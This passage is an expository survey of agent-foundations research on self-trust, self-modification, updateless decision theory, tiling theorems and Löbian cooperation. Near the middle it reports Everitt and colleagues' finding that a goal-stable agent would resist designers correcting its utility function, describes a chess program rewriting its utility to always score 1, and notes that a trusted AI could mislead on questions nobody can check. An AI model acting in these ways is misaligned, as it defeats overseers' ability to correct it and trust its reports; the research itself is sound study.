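The algorithm is also very slow, because it finds its prices by brute-force search and cannot focus on the questions that matter. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, though they hope that approximations with much simpler traders might work in limited domains.

### Estimates that respond to arguments

A machine that has to decide today would do better with a method whose self-trust doesn't depend on waiting. Christiano, Neyman and Xu's 2022 work on heuristic arguments suggested one, an estimator that could raise its estimate after learning that a good argument for doing so exists. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to state exactly how such an estimator's current estimates should relate to its later ones.

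A heuristic estimator G is a hypothetical algorithm that receives a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments, and returns its best estimate of Y given those arguments. It generalises a proof checker and, like one, doesn't have to come up with the arguments itself. For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, G should count each one as 4.5 and estimate 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate should be 78, the correct answer.

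Christiano and colleagues argue that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and they propose two conditions. The first, iterated estimation, is that when G has only some of the arguments, its guess at what it would say with more of them equals its present guess:

G(G(Y | more arguments) | fewer arguments) = G(Y | fewer arguments).

Before seeing the proof about √101, G should expect its later guess to be 90 on average. Logical inductors eventually satisfy a similar condition for their later prices, but the condition on G is exact and applies to every expression from the start.

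The second condition, error orthogonality, is that G should expect no correlation between its error about Y and its estimate of any other quantity X, as long as the estimate of X uses only arguments that the estimate of Y also uses. If G tended to guess too low for Y whenever its estimate of X was high, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of its estimate of X.

Both conditions concern G's estimates of its own output, so a bad estimator might satisfy them with a special rule that answers questions about its later guesses by repeating its present guess, whatever arguments it would consider in between. This is the old problem with self-endorsement, and the rule would take only a few lines of code. It would also be hard to check whether an estimator without such a rule met the conditions, because that would require working out how a complicated algorithm estimates its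 own output.

As an alternative, Christiano and colleagues explore comparing the guesses with the true values. Over a given distribution of expressions, G's errors should average zero and shouldn't correlate with certain simple predictors. An estimator can't pass this test just because its own estimates of its error are low. But the test depends on the choice of distribution, and passing it may take too much computation. For one problem about products of correlated random variables, Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is feasible for that problem. For the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, they use ordinary linear regression to find an estimator that is accurate with respect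 to three predictors. But they have not found a general estimator that meets their conditions for a good one.

### When one inductor should trust another

Demski is now using logical inductors to study trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a project description from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, proposes a model with two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. Another MATS description begins with an agent that trusts itself, which it calls a simpler but already difficult case.

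The profit argument for self-trust doesn't carry over to two inductors. The trader with Ticket One was safe because the inductor would pay more than 70 cents for a share of φ on the later day. If Ticket One refers to a second inductor's price, the second inductor may price φ at 90 cents while the first will pay only 20. The trader then can't profit from the first inductor's prices unless φ is later settled.

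A track record can give the first inductor some reason to trust the second. If the first inductor can see the second's prices, and the process soon settles many of the questions, a trader could buy in the first market whenever the second market's price is higher. If the second inductor is better informed, the trader makes money until the first inductor's prices take account of the second's. But the process never settles some questions, and two inductors may disagree forever on sentences that PA can't decide. A good record is also weaker evidence when it comes from an intelligent agent, because MATS notes that such agents can "negate otherwise-robust empirical patterns, often deliberately". An AI system that answered every checkable question correctly would earn the first inductor's trust on questions of that kind, but it could still mislead on questions that nobody can check.

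## Decision-makers that would not change themselves

A logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices, but prices alone don't determine what to do. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it never prefers to replace it with another rule. This condition resembles Lewis's, that a method should not rank a rival above itself, but it applies to choices. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, most existing decision theories fail this test.

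### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described one way to fail the test. Omega, a being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules.

Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a commitment to refuse is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer win the $100, and paying only loses $10. An agent that updates on what it sees therefore refuses. If it knows about the game in advance, it would rather rewrite its program so that it will pay, a change worth up to $45.

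Threats raise the same problem. A country may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, retaliating would hurt the country and deter nothing. An agent that updates would like to bind itself to retaliate, because otherwise nobody will believe the threat.

Refusing Omega seems defensible as a rational choice. The agent knows that the coin landed heads, and if it had foreseen the game, following its own rule would have led it to prepare. But this doesn't justify the rule as a design for a machine that can edit its own program, because such a machine would abandon the rule as soon as it foresaw a game of this kind.

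### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything, so it always calculates expected utility with its prior credences, and it pays Omega the $10.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, handles one observation at a time. For each possible response, it calculates the expected utility supposing that it responds to the observation that way, then picks the response with the highest value. UDT 1.1, from 2010, compares whole policies, each of which lists a response to every possible observation.

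Demski and colleagues distinguish the two with a thought experiment. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and has it choose again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout.

UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does on the other try. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other try, pressing green now is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red will do so both times, and its expectation will be correct. If nobody told the agent which try it was on, both presses would be responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would choose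 green.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". How much it ignores evidence depends on the problem. For example, in a variant of Omega's game, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees 99 practice tosses, all heads. The chance of heads on the real toss is now 100/101.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after these same practice tosses, UDT 1.1 refuses, because heads is almost certain and paying is worthwhile only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But Omega might instead pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. UDT 1.1 then pays.

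This makes UDT only as good as its prior, which is a serious problem for a machine with limited computing time. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so the machine has little reason to honour commitments based on them. Open-minded versions of UDT would change some probabilities without updating fully. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions that a better prior should meet, but they describe these ideas as preliminary.

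### Theorems about leaving oneself alone

In *Understanding Trust*, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust in this sense is relative to a list of possible modifications.

In the formal model, some actions rewrite entries in the agent's policy table. Each of these actions has a lookalike that appears the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. The effective policy replaces every rewriting action with its lookalike and fills in the new entries directly, so it produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting.

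The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. For example, expected utility may depend on whether the agent walks east, but not on whether its program is written in C++. Any policy that includes rewriting has an effective policy that includes none, and by fairness the two have the same expected utility. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

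Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent using UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a choice it will make later. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust its later choices without predicting them, which makes UDT 1.0 a better test.

Their second theorem covers UDT 1.0 and adds the assumption of *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good by itself as the actual response. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a rewriting action after some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response to that observation looks at least as good as the rewriting action. That response rewrites nothing, so this contradicts the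 strict preference.

The button example violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the best policy, but an agent that expects to press red judges each green press worse. Demski and colleagues complain that their theorem derives trust from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Their third theorem is meant to do better by having the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose that on Monday an agent can either just do its work or also fix in advance how it will respond to Tuesday's situation. The theorem has five assumptions.

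- **Limited self-modification:** a rewriting action fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the fixed response doesn't rewrite anything.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** fixing Tuesday's response is worth exactly as much as the lookalike would be if the agent were going to give that response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** consider the best pair of responses for the two days, with no rewriting on Monday. If the agent supposes only that Tuesday's response will be "whatever the best pair calls for", its best Monday action is worth at least as much as that pair.
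- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the Tuesday response in the best pair is also the best one when considered alone.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that its response on Tuesday will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know which response that is.

The proof has five steps.

1. By fine-grained fairness, fixing Tuesday's response is worth the same as a particular pair, namely the lookalike on Monday and the fixed response on Tuesday.
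2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best Monday action without rewriting, supposing that Tuesday's response is whatever the best pair calls for.
4. By action coordination, we can change this supposition to "Tuesday's response is whatever is best when considered alone".
5. The agent is already certain of that, so the supposition makes no difference. The best Monday action without rewriting is therefore worth at least as much as fixing Tuesday's response.

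This agent doesn't need to know in advance what it will do. But Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax almost violates the Vingean principle, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which raises the difficulties of self-referential probability.

### How much trust the theorems assume

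The button example is a useful test of the new assumptions. Suppose that on the first try the agent can press green and also fix its second press as green, which is worth $10. If it is 90 percent confident that it will press green on the second try anyway, pressing green without fixing anything is worth $9, so the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because steps 3 to 5 together require it to expect $10 without rewriting, the same amount the best pair would give. It can expect that only if it is certain that it will press green the second time. So the later assumptions keep the assumed trust but divide it into parts that people can examine separately.

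An appendix to the paper proves a variant that assumes learning one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. Fixing Tuesday's response is then worth no more than the lookalike together with the best Tuesday response. By a similar assumption of faith, this combination is worth no more than the lookalike together with "whatever is best on Tuesday". The agent already expects to do whatever is best on Tuesday, so fixing the response is worth no more than the lookalike alone. This version rules out the buttons example even more directly, because the best second press is whichever colour matches the first.

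*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes the third theorem. If faith in joint argmax falls short by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, the agent prefers rewriting by at most ε. In the example with the buttons, both amounts are $1. The note argues that the average shortfall approaches zero for an agent that learns. The agent can ensure this by continuing to try every pair of responses, but less and less often. The result holds only in the long run, and each modification may still change only one response. Demski and colleagues doubt that learning could ever justify trust in unlimited modifications, because an agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a permanent change.

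Another weakness of the 2025 theorems is that they put self-modifying actions in a separate class and assume that these actions always succeed and have known effects. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 ILIAD conference, drops this separation. Any action may now disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent makes its own estimate of how likely that is. This seems more realistic, since a robot can damage its processor by falling down the stairs as well as by opening its own case. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

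### Judging changes by present goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler model to show what can go wrong when an agent evaluates changes to itself. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and can replace its policy or its utility function at any time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The paper compares three kinds of agent.

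- A *hedonistic* agent judges future events by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every outcome a utility of 1. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it type a command to make this change, and then stop caring about chess.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its present policy would still be choosing them. It is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident.
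- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and correctly predicts what a modified version of itself would do.

They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in situations that actually arise. Suppose its first action installed a policy that would do worse than the original after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability, so installing that policy would have a lower expected value than keeping the original. An optimal policy wouldn't take that action, and the same argument applies at each later step.

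The realistic agent updates on what it sees but has no wish to rewrite itself. This is consistent with the lesson of Omega's game because the model assumes that what the agent observes depends on its actions and not on its program. Omega breaks this assumption by paying based on what the agent would have done.

Stability isn't always desirable. Once the hedonistic chess program has changed its utility function, it has no reason to change again, even though its new goal is worthless. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, and that it may modify itself so that it no longer learns or explores. Demski and colleagues treat accepting correction as another form of trust, in which the machine has no preference to interfere with the people who modify it.

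### When the agent reasons imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate upper bounds on how much future value imperfect agents can lose, which the table lists. In the last row, δ is the correct discount factor and k is −1/log₂γ, rounded up.

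| Imperfection | Bound | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are within ε of the best expected total, judged at the start | At step t, the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, all 10 from step 45 |
| Utility function off by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 out of 10 |
| Probabilities off by up to ε at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 1.65 out of 10 |
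| Discount factor γ is too low | (δᵏ + δᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − δ) − δᵏ⁻¹(γᵏ + γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ)) | δ = 0.99: about 87 out of 100 |

Only the first bound grows over time. A loss of x at step t counts as γᵗ⁻¹x at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start may lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With the numbers in the table, an agent could work perfectly for 44 steps, replacing its policy at each one, and then do nothing useful from then on. Valued at the start, the loss is less than 0.1 out of a possible 10.

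Agents with wrong beliefs or goals that still optimise perfectly don't deteriorate in this way, because they accept only changes that are just as good by their own nearly correct standards. But their losses can be large from the start. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers seven steps of full reward followed by nothing to seven steps of nothing followed by full reward forever. Judged by δ = 0.99, this choice loses about 86 out of 100.

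Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification is the danger for agents that optimise imperfectly. Their example seems to illustrate the effect of discounting more than that of self-modification, since a fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 45. Their comparison favours agents that can't modify themselves only if those agents stay within ε of the best value in every situation, not just at the start. The bounds also describe worst cases, so they don't imply that a typical agent will deteriorate.

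### Löb's theorem without certainty

The agents in these theorems avoid the Löbian obstacle because they use probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013). Löb's proof uses the condition □A → □□A. The matching condition for credences would be "if my credence in A is at least 0.99, I am certain that it is at least 0.99".

The reflection principle of Christiano and co-authors is slightly weaker, because an agent whose credence is exactly 0.99 need not be certain that it is at least 0.99. Löb's self-referring sentence becomes "if my credence in this sentence is at least 0.99, then A". The agent can't confirm that condition exactly, so the proof fails.

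A comment under the post points out that the credences that Christiano and co-authors proved to exist must violate any probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so no other proof could have worked. A coherent agent gives the contradiction 0 = 1 a credence of 0, and by the reflection principle it is certain that this credence is below 0.01. It is therefore certain of "if my credence in 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the condition is false. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the agent would then have to be confident that 0 = 1.

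### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem can also be useful, because it lets programs cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that both find such proofs and cooperate. Demski is optimistic about instead using a lemma by James Payor, which states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

| Line | The theory proves | Reason |
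|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, condition 1 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Let x be the statement "all the programs in this group cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it can prove □x → x, "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we all do". If □(□x → x) holds, every program finds a proof of □x → x and cooperates, so x is true. The theory can prove this implication from the programs' definitions, which gives line 3. By the lemma, it then proves that they all cooperate.

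The programs also aren't exploited by a member of the group that always defects. In that case x is false. If the programs could prove □x → x, Löb's theorem would give them a proof of x. But a theory that proves only truths can't prove x, so they can't prove □x → x and don't cooperate.

Demski hopes that Payor's lemma will make this kind of cooperation more robust, and the proof suggests why it might. It uses neither a self-referring sentence nor □A → □□A, the condition that causes trouble for credences. We can therefore read □x as "our credence in x is at least 0.9". Line 2 still holds because x implies "□x → x", so coherent credences give "□x → x" at least as much credence as x. Line 5 holds because theorems have a credence of 1. Agents that share their credences, and can prove these two facts about them, could cooperate when they are merely confident that mutual confidence would lead everyone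 to cooperate.
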